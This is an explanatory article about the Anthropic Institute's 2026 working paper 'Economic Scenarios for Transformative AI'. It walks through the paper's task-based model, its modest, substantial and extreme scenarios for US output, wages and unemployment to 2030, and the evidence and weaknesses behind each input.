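# Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI: the Anthropic Institute's 2026 model of the US economy to 2030

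## The paper, its authors and the terms it uses

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) is a working paper by five economists, Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the US economy between 2026 and 2030. It centers on a mathematical model. A user enters assumptions about AI, such as how much work it can do and how often people use it for that work, and the model calculates paths for output, wages, unemployment and the split of income between workers and owners of capital. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026 as Working Paper No. 2026-02, along with a survey of 10,980 US adults and Anthropic's interactive web tool, *What will our economic future look like?* The paper considers three sets of assumptions, labeled modest, substantial and extreme. Under these, GDP at the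 start of 2030 is respectively 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and because economists use different frameworks, it is hard to see exactly what they disagree about. One economist may expect little from AI because she thinks it can do few tasks, another because he thinks firms will be slow to adopt it. Korinek and colleagues want to express such views in one framework, so that economists can argue about "a few measurable parameters" instead. Some differences in assumptions don't change the model's results. For example, one person might think that by 2030 AI will be able to do half of all tasks but that people will use it for those tasks only a fifth of the time, while another thinks it will be able to do a fifth of all tasks and that people will use it half the time. Only the product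 of the two numbers matters in the model, and both people have assumed that AI does a tenth of the work, so they will get the same economy if they agree on everything else.

### The Institute and the authors

Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude AI models, introduced the Institute on March 11, 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). In its launch statement, Anthropic put its co-founder Jack Clark in charge, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit, and combined three existing research teams under him: one that stress-tests AI systems, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the wider economy. About 30 people worked there at the start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact*. "Internal think tank" is a fair description,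 because in the research agenda it published in May, Anthropic (2026) committed the Institute both to sharing its findings with the public and to shaping the company's own decisions.

Korinek was one of the founding hires. He took leave from his economics professorship at the University of Virginia to lead the work on transformative AI, the field's term for AI that would change the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Jones, who holds a chair at Stanford's business school, joined later, also on leave. He co-leads an advisory group on productivity and jobs for the US central bank, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics, according to the podcast host's introduction in thetranscriptdesk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Sacher and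 Cotter designed the survey and ran it with the polling firm Morning Consult.

The two professors had set out their views earlier in the year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni in May, Jones (2026) described two possibilities, one in which AI dramatically accelerates growth and one in which it is "business as usual". In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June, Korinek (2026) told central bankers that AI could soon outperform humans across all cognitive tasks. He said he was speaking for himself. In the paper, the authors likewise state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of Anthropic or the Institute, and that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Economists outside the company, among them Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

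Anthropic, the publisher, sells the technology whose effects the paper describes. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that the company began marketing its shares to investors two months after the paper appeared. Clark "provided direction throughout" the project, according to the tool's credits. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put his wealth after the stock market listing at an estimated $23.3 billion and noted that he had pledged 80 percent of his equity to charity. It is not obvious which way these financial interests would push the results. A seller of AI benefits if customers expect large productivity gains but loses if voters expect mass unemployment, and the extreme scenario contains both. Anyone can recompute the model's results, because its equations and parameter values are published. The inputs need more care because some, including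 the estimate of how much work already involves AI, are based on Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, usually with a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. A scenario describes what will happen if some condition is met, such as a river rising by a meter if ten centimeters of rain fall, and it can be correct even if the condition is never met. Korinek and colleagues offer only scenarios, which they write "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) also reports that they would not say which outcome is more likely.

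Readers cannot average the three scenarios into an expected outcome because the authors give them no weights, and the substantial scenario is not a best guess merely because it sits in the middle. An objection to the paper can be either that an assumption about AI is implausible or that the model produces the wrong result from it. McCrory defended the exercise to Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, by saying that scenarios allow planning and that people have some say over which future arrives. At the end, the authors call preparing for disruption "the prudent course", which is advice about risk that a reader can accept while thinking the extreme scenario unlikely.

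### Levels, gaps and shares

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, a little over $30 trillion for the United States. Its level and its growth rate are easy to confuse. Suppose an economy that grows 2 percent a year adopts an invention that permanently makes it 1 percent more productive. Growth rises to about 3 percent in the year of adoption and returns to 2 percent the next year, but the level of GDP stays 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

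Most of the paper's results are gaps of this kind. The authors compare each scenario with a no-AI path, the course the economy would take in the model if AI did not exist, on which GDP grows 2 percent a year and wages grow 1.67 percent a year after inflation. A gap from that path is not a change from today. Take an office worker who earns $100,000 in mid-2026. On the no-AI path she would earn about $106,000 at the start of 2030, in constant prices. If she actually earns $103,000, her pay has risen by 3 percent and is also about 3 percent below its no-AI path. (Results for "2030" refer to the start of that year, only three and a half years after mid-2026.)

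Every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. The labor share is the part people are paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and computers. The model starts with a labor share of 60 percent and a capital share of 40 percent. Workers can earn more in total while their share falls. If output rises from 100 to 110 and the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, labor income rises from 60 to 62.7. The starting value of 60 percent is a convention, and published figures vary with the definition; Brown cites a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

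Output can grow because people work more, because they have more capital to work with, or because they get more out of the same labor and capital. Economists call the last of these growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, and measure it as the growth that labor and capital don't account for. On the no-AI path, for example, GDP grows 2 percent a year, the labor force 0.33 percent and the capital stock 2 percent. Labor receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, so labor contributes 0.2 points of GDP growth (0.6 × 0.33) and capital 0.8 points (0.4 × 2). The remaining 1 point is TFP growth.

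### Elasticities and log points

An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. The paper's elasticity of capital supply is 3, so if the price of renting capital rises 1 percent, the capital stock ends up 3 percent larger. A second elasticity, 0.5, measures how readily the economy substitutes one task for another. If reviewing contracts becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to other work, the economy does only about 5 percent more of it relative to other work, so contract review takes a smaller share of total spending.

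Log points are differences between natural logarithms. For small changes they are nearly the same as percentages, so 0.02 log points is about 2 percent, but for large changes the two differ. In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.45 log points on each task done with it. Since *e* to the power 0.45 is about 1.57, a worker who used to review 100 contracts in a month can now review 157. The cost of each review falls by 36 percent, because 1 divided by 1.57 is 0.64. The percentages for the rise in output and the fall in cost are different, but in logs both changes are 0.45. Successive gains in logs can also be added together, which keeps the model's formulas short.

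### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The model treats work as a collection of tasks and does not represent AI taking over a whole job. The tool uses the example of a nurse, whose job continues with a different mix of tasks. AI does not change some of her tasks, such as bathing a patient. It helps her with others, such as drafting discharge instructions or planning the shift's care schedule, which economists call augmentation. It may do some tasks outright, such as charting vital signs or ordering supplies for the ward, which is automation. New tasks may also appear, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

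Korinek and colleagues divide tasks further into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance of it. This distinction lets AI spread gradually in the model, since lawyers can review some contracts with AI while still reviewing others without it.

### The two groups of occupations

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, whose tasks AI directly affects, and those in all other occupations, whose tasks it does not directly affect. The term for the first group in the tool is "knowledge workers". The authors sort people by the 22 major groups of the US government's occupational classification.

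| Group | Share of employment | Major groups included |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | 62.4 percent | Management; business and financial operations; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; life, physical and social science; community and social service; legal; education and libraries; arts, design, entertainment, sports and media; healthcare practitioners and technicians; sales; office and administrative support |
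| All other occupations | 37.6 percent | Healthcare support; protective service; food preparation and serving; building and grounds cleaning and maintenance; personal care and service; farming, fishing and forestry; construction and extraction; installation, maintenance and repair; production; transportation and material moving |

Registered nurses are healthcare practitioners, so the paper classifies them as cognitive workers, the group that loses jobs to AI. Yet the tool's text says that coders and call center agents may have to switch to less exposed "jobs like electrician and nurse". The same inconsistency appears in the paper, where the example of how hard it is to move between the groups is a software engineer who cannot become an electrician or a nurse overnight. Under the paper's classification, an engineer who retrains as a nurse stays in the cognitive group. The healthcare jobs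 in the other group are those in healthcare support, such as nursing assistants and home health aides.

The slip doesn't affect the calculations, which use survey data sorted by major group, but it does show how coarse the division is. The authors set the long-run limit of AI's reach at all the work of the cognitive occupations. Taken literally, that includes bathing patients, which is the tool's example of something AI can't do. They acknowledge that any two-way split is a simplification. The model also makes no allowance for rapid advances in robotics that would bring physical work within reach, and this is the main reason the authors stop at 2030.

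### How the parts connect

The model links AI to unemployment through a series of steps. It begins with assumptions about how many of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much cheaper it makes them each time, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks arise for people. Cheaper tasks raise output, and how the extra income is split between wages and capital depends largely on how easily the economy can add capital. Employers need fewer cognitive workers where AI takes over tasks, while demand for what other workers produce rises as the economy grows richer, so jobs shift from cognitive work to other occupations. Cognitive wages are slow to fall, so employers lay workers off, and those workers are unemployed during the time it takes them to find jobs in unfamiliar occupations. The model also includes a weaker effect,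 in which a larger economy spends more on research and so discovers new ideas slightly faster.

Most of these parts come from established theory. The model treats automation as the transfer of particular tasks from workers to machines, an approach that goes back to Joseph Zeira's work in 1998 and draws heavily on later papers by Autor, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Its treatment of unemployment draws on the search-and-matching models of Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, in which vacancies and unemployment coexist because employers and workers take time to find each other. The research channel follows a theory of growth that Jones published in 1995. In that theory, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a one-time increase in research raises the long-run level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

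## The three scenarios and their results for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the same model three times, changing only the assumptions about AI, about how many new tasks arise for people, and about how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. A chart Brown drew from the tool's data shows GDP at about $31 trillion in January 2026 and at $33.6 trillion in January 2030 on the no-AI path.

### The economy in each scenario

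In the modest scenario, AI is a useful technology that barely shows up in national statistics. People use it for 4 percent of the economy's task instances, and it does half of those outright. GDP is $34.1 trillion, 1.6 percent above the no-AI path, or about ten extra months of ordinary growth. Pay in both groups of occupations is slightly higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 3.9 percent instead of 3.8. In the tool, Anthropic compares these effects to those of the internet.

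In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12 percent of task instances, and it does three quarters of those without a worker. GDP is $36.3 trillion, which the no-AI path would not reach for another four years. Growth over the final twelve months is 5.4 percent, faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Pay in cognitive occupations is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while workers in all other occupations earn 5.9 percent more than they would have. The labor share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, which is noticeable but well within the country's past range.

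In the extreme scenario, which has no precedent, AI does 30 percent of all task instances, nine tenths of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. GDP is $44.4 trillion, a level it would not reach until around 2044 without AI. More than one in five cognitive jobs has disappeared, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Overall unemployment is 11.9 percent, compared with an annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. Cognitive workers who still have jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while workers in all other occupations earn a third more because labor there has become scarce. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require very fast adoption and recursively self-improving AI, meaning systems that do much of the work of building better systems.

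The table gives the main results that Korinek and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, gap from the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous twelve months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Average wage, gap from the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, gap | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
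| Wage in all other occupations, gap | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Labor share of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

### How to read the numbers

The growth rates in the table cover only the last twelve months. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 percent a year, with growth reaching 15.4 percent in the last twelve months. The table's rates are in log points, and 15.4 log points is an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent. Working backward from the paper's figures, GDP at the start of 2029 is about 16 percent above the no-AI path, so half of the final gap opens in the last year. The tool's statement that the economy would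 double every 4.5 years assumes the final year's rate continues. Its description of the substantial scenario as growth at twice the normal rate matches the average since early 2026, about 4 percent a year, rather than the 5.4 percent of the last twelve months.

In the substantial scenario, the office worker who earned $100,000 in mid-2026 earns about $105,700 by 2030, a rise of almost 6 percent, but 0.3 percent less than the $106,000 she would earn on the no-AI path. In the extreme scenario, her pay falls by about 6 percent from mid-2026, to roughly $94,000, while an electrician on $60,000 would earn about $85,000. According to the tool's text, wages for knowledge workers "don't rise" in the substantial scenario and fall by more than 10 percent by 2030 in the extreme one. This is misleading because both statements are true relative to the no-AI path, but a reader will take them as changes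 from today.

The employment row needs a similar adjustment because it shows employment as a share of the labor force, which grows by 0.33 percent a year, or a little over 1 percent by 2030. In the modest scenario, cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent relative to the labor force, but the number of people in cognitive jobs rises slightly. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent relative to the labor force, but the number of people in cognitive jobs falls by just under 3 percent.

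The share of work done by AI also depends on whether it is measured against all work or only cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all task instances in the economy. These are all in cognitive occupations, which account for 62.4 percent of task instances, so AI does 48 percent of cognitive work (0.30 divided by 0.624). Brown's "nearly a third of the economy's work" and the paper abstract's "almost half of today's cognitive work" therefore describe the same result. AI does 19 percent of cognitive work in the substantial scenario and 6 percent in the modest one. In the tool, AI in the substantial scenario is described as "capable of doing half of all knowledge work", but people use it for only two fifths of the work it could do.

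### Why the paths separate late

The three runs share a starting point. In mid-2026, by the authors' estimate, AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, which makes 1.4 percent of all task instances. From there the affected mass and the diffusion share each follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that describes how many technologies have spread. For the diffusion share *d* the formula is

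d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where 1 is the ceiling (every instance), κ sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which the curve is halfway up and rising fastest. The affected mass has the same formula with a ceiling of 0.624, all cognitive work. The mid-2026 value and the assumed 2030 value together determine κ and t₀, so the scenarios differ in steepness but pass through the same point in 2026.

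A quantity low on such a curve grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, so its early increases are small even when that percentage is large. In the extreme scenario, the diffusion share rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 14 percent at the start of 2027, then to 25, 42 and 60 percent at the start of 2028, 2029 and 2030. Multiplying the diffusion share by the affected mass gives the share of all task instances done with AI. The paper states this share only for 2030, and the values below for January 2027, 2028 and 2029 are calculated from its formulas.

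| Share of all task instances done with AI, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| January 2027 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| January 2028 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| January 2029 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| January 2030 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

The extreme and modest scenarios are one percentage point apart at the start of 2027 and 26 points apart three years later. Korinek and colleagues write that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. That is slightly overstated for the use of AI, since just over a fifth of the increase in the extreme scenario happens by the end of 2027.

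The S-shape only partly explains why the scenarios separate late. If the affected mass and the diffusion share rose in straight lines to the same 2030 values, AI would do about 9 percent of task instances at the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario, not much more than the 7.5 percent in the table. The scenarios would still separate late because the model multiplies these two rising quantities together. For the effect on productivity, it also multiplies by the gain per instance, which itself rises in the substantial and extreme scenarios.

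In the extreme scenario, diffusion rises fastest in mid-2029, so the 15.4 percent growth rate comes from near the steepest part of the curve. AI can take on at most 62.4 percent of task instances in this model, about twice the 2030 level, so growth from wider use would have to slow as AI use neared that limit. The 4.5-year doubling time therefore only illustrates how fast growth is in the final year, and the model gives no reason to expect that pace to last beyond 2030.

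### The estimates behind each scenario

The three scenarios are meant to span the range of published predictions, and "Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" names the predictions that each one resembles. Most of these predictions give an annual gain over about ten years, so they are most fairly compared with what AI adds to annual growth in the model.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates that can serve as reference points for the modest scenario. One, by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and prominent skeptic, first circulated in 2024 and has AI adding about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The other, published the same year by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has it adding 0.25 to 0.6 points. In the last year of the modest scenario, AI adds about 0.2 points, which is nearly three times Acemoglu's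 figure and just under the bottom of the OECD's range. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu should therefore expect a smaller effect than the one in the modest scenario.

The substantial scenario corresponds to forecasts that banks and consultants circulated in 2023. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add roughly 1.5 points a year to labor productivity growth. At that rate, output would take more than five years to rise 8 percent above its old path, but in the substantial scenario most of the rise happens in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues also list a 2023 McKinsey Global Institute report and a 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, but their different inputs gave a result at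 least seven times as large.

The authors seem wrong to place the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that projects the effects of economic policy, alongside Goldman Sachs. Karger and colleagues report that the group's 2025 projection, by Alexander Arnon, has AI raising GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The 2035 gain is smaller and comes later than the modest scenario's 1.6 percent by 2030.

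The estimates from 2023 and 2024 reflect what economists thought when GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the leading model. Aghion and Bunel, for instance, started from ratings of which tasks GPT-4 could speed up. A newer estimate of the same kind, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), used a similar share of exposed tasks (19.9 percent) and a labor share of 57 percent but assumed a much larger productivity effect of 175 percent. It based that effect on experiments in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Multiplying the three numbers gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year, which is close to the average pace of the substantial scenario.

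For the extreme scenario, the authors cite work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any task a person can. This includes models by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, by Tom Davidson, and by Ege Erdil and co-authors (the GATE model), as well as *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast published in 2025. Karger and colleagues attribute to Korinek's work on AGI a case in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, and they cite an earlier report by Davidson that discussed growth of around 30 percent. These resemble the extreme scenario more in how fast growth is than in what produces it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the 18 percent as a steady-state rate in a case where capital can substitute perfectly for labor. In the extreme scenario, people still do all the physical work, their scarcity raises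 the average wage, and 15.4 percent is one year's growth on a curve that later flattens.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on expectations comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that US GDP would grow by 2.4 or 2.5 percent a year over 2025–2029. Growth in the three scenarios, calculated from their GDP index, averages roughly 2.2, 3.6 and 7.9 percent a year over the same period. The typical respondent thus expected growth between the modest and substantial scenarios, and closer to the modest one, although a growth forecast also reflects things other than AI.

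Respondents then made forecasts assuming "rapid" AI progress, with systems that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Such AI would be at least as capable as in the extreme scenario, and it includes robots, which Korinek and colleagues leave out. Even so, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.3 percent a year, and the median AI expert and superforecaster 3.7 percent, close to the substantial scenario's average. Economists put unemployment in 2030 at 6 percent, half the extreme scenario's rate. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 5.5 percent, though some of the AI experts expected it to exceed 10 percent.

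On average, the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 14 percent. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over long-run outcomes came mostly from different views about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views about how capable AI would become. In written explanations, economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to limited supplies of energy, chips and data centers. In the terms of Korinek and colleagues' model, many of the economists expect a large affected mass and a small diffusion share. The extreme scenario requires both to be large within three and a half years.

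Forecasts from later in 2026 are somewhat higher. For the next 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They contrasted this with a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent. The economist Gad Levanon expected 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). In an October *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists, 54 percent expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all of the G20 economies over ten years, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, though this does not measure the size of the gains.

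Clark, the Institute's head, has since argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", as reported in EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That is the extreme scenario's figure. A wager from November 2026 is on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes reported that the economist Arnold Kling read its terms as four to one against, which implies a probability of about 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, output per person rises by about 16 percent during 2029, so whoever bet on fast growth would win four years before the deadline.

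## What AI is assumed to do, and the evidence for each input

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five numbers. The affected mass, the diffusion share and the gain per instance determine how much AI raises productivity. The automation share and the reinstatement ratio determine how much work passes from people to machines.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Evidence behind it |
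|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Records of Claude use; ratings of what language models could do |
| Diffusion share | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Census Bureau surveys of firms |
| Gain per instance, log points | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Field trials and studies of early adopters |
| Automation share | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Records of Claude use |
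| Reinstatement ratio | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | US history since 1947 |

Most of the evidence concerns the present, and the authors call the 2030 values assumptions. The results for 2030 depend almost entirely on those values, because output in any month of the model follows mostly from that month's inputs. The exceptions are the slow accumulation of new ideas and the workers who are still between jobs. If people had used AI for 3 percent of task instances in mid-2026 instead of 1.4 percent, with the same 2030 values, GDP in 2030 would be nearly the same. Better measurement of the present would therefore change the estimate of how far AI has to advance by 2030, and so how plausible a scenario looks, but it would hardly change the scenario's results.

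### The affected mass

The affected mass is the share of the economy's labor tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. Its starting value comes from observed exposure, a measure Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced in an Anthropic research note in March 2026. They began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks in about 800 occupations. They counted a task as covered if a language model could make it at least twice as fast, according to ratings that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), and if Claude's usage records showed enough people using it for that task at work. A covered task received full weight if Claude did it outright and half weight if Claude only assisted. Massenkoff and McCrory then averaged across each occupation's tasks according to the time workers spend on them.

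Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Some tasks scored zero even though a language model could clearly help with them. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The average is 0.22 in cognitive occupations, 0.01 in all others, and 0.14 across the whole economy.

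Korinek and colleagues call 0.14 conservative because it gives assistive use half weight, counts rarely used tasks as zero and relies on data from late 2025. The half weight is a bigger problem than they suggest. It suits Massenkoff and McCrory's aim of measuring how much AI threatens jobs, but the model's automation share already separates assistance from replacement, so assistance is discounted twice. If half of the covered use were assistive, giving assistive use full weight would raise the figure from 0.14 to about 0.19. Weighting by pay, as the model's definition requires, would probably raise it further, because 0.14 matches an average weighted by number of workers, and the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more than those with no exposure.

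Another weakness is that the measure uses one company's product to represent all AI use. If office workers regularly use ChatGPT for a task but never Claude, the measure treats that task as not affected by AI. It also probably gives programming too much weight. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy and note that surveys also find AI use concentrated in cognitive occupations. The survey findings support their division of the economy into two groups, but don't show that 0.14 is the right level. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses data from ChatGPT, so it should be possible to check the measure against a second assistant.

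For 2030 the authors rely on the feasibility ratings alone. Eloundou and colleagues combined human experts' judgments with classifications by GPT-4. They scored a task 1 if a language model alone could double its speed, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. They concluded that about 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. The scenario values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, which amount to 32, 48 and 80 percent of cognitive work, run from the low end of these ratings to near the high end.

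The starting value therefore counts tasks for which people already use Claude, while the 2030 values count tasks that a language model could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The gap between the two measures is large. In computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings cover 94 percent of tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory observed use in only 33 percent. Some of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 or 0.50 thus comes from a change in what is measured and would require no progress in AI.

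The starting value of 0.14 for the share of tasks AI can affect makes little difference to the model's results. Suppose AI could instead affect 30 percent of tasks in mid-2026, with a diffusion share of only 4.7 percent, so that it still did 1.4 percent of task instances. With the substantial scenario's 2030 values, the paper's formulas then give 3.9 percent of task instances at the start of 2028 and 7.2 percent at the start of 2029, compared with 3.9 and 7.1 percent in the scenario itself. But 0.14 should not be read as a measure of what AI could do in 2026.

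The ratings also reflect the language models of early 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when such models would develop or how fast people would adopt them. The high end of their range is a judgment about what GPT-4 and software built around it could do, so it isn't a natural upper limit for 2030.

### The diffusion share

The diffusion share is the fraction of instances of affected tasks that people do with AI, and it starts at 0.10. No survey measures it. The closest source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. As of August 2025, the survey asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks, so a firm would answer yes whether it had used AI once or all day. Appel and colleagues report that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in fall 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025. Korinek and colleagues cite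 higher figures for late 2025: 18 percent of firms used AI, these firms employed 32 percent of workers, and in 23 percent of firms workers used generative AI in their own tasks. A jump this large within a few months suggests that the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

"Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI" then reduces these shares to 0.10, on the grounds that firms with AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Lowering the shares is surely right, but the size of the reduction is a guess. If all AI use happened at the firms that employ 32 percent of workers, a diffusion share of 0.10 would mean people there used AI for nearly a third of the instances of affected tasks, which seems high. But many employees use AI whether or not their firm reports it. In a 2025 Gallup poll that Appel and colleagues cite, 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work,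 up from 20 percent in 2023.

From 0.10 the diffusion share rises along the logistic curve given earlier. The curve is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the share of instances done with AI divided by the share done without it. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year. In the substantial scenario the diffusion share goes from 0.10 to 0.40, so the odds go from 0.10/0.90, or one to nine, to 0.40/0.60, or two to three. That is a sixfold increase in three and a half years, and the steepness of the curve is

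κ = ln(6) / 3.5 = 0.51.

The odds grow each year by a factor of *e*^0.51, or about 1.67. The diffusion share rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 15.6 percent in mid-2027, 23.6 percent in mid-2028, 34.0 percent in mid-2029 and 40 percent at the start of 2030. The yearly increases get larger because the curve is steepest at its halfway point, which it reaches in the fall of 2030. The same calculation gives a yearly factor of 1.26 in the modest scenario and 2.10 in the extreme one.

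These factors can be compared with how fast AI has spread so far. In the Census figures for 2023 to 2025, the odds that a firm used AI grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and in the Gallup figures, the odds that an employee used it grew by about 1.6. Both rates are close to the one in the substantial scenario, while the modest scenario would require adoption to slow considerably. Neither series is conclusive, because both count users, and task instances could grow faster than the number of users if people who already use AI go on to use it for more of their work.

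There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes. Appel and colleagues found signs of an obstacle particular to AI. Companies that used Claude for complex tasks tended to give it long inputs, such as large collections of code or documents. If the necessary information is scattered across a firm or has never been written down, the firm may have to reorganize before AI is of much use. For example, a sales strategy for a major client may depend on what account managers remember about earlier conversations.

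### The gain per instance

The gain per instance is how much the cost of a task instance falls when AI does it or helps with it. It starts at 0.30 log points in the modest scenario, 0.35 in the substantial and 0.45 in the extreme, so the scenarios differ about the present as well as the future. By 2030, it is still 0.30 in the modest scenario, but has risen by 0.028 a year to 0.45 in the substantial scenario and by 0.10 a year to 0.80 in the extreme. At these 2030 values, a task that used to take a worker an hour would take 44, 38 or 27 minutes, respectively.

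Korinek and colleagues chose the starting values to reflect field trials, including one by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, and evidence from firms at the frontier of AI use, including a study of work at Anthropic itself. They note that their values are about a quarter of the 1.6 log points estimated in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory.

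Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate, for each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using Claude saved about 80 percent of the time. An 80 percent saving means the work is done five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6.

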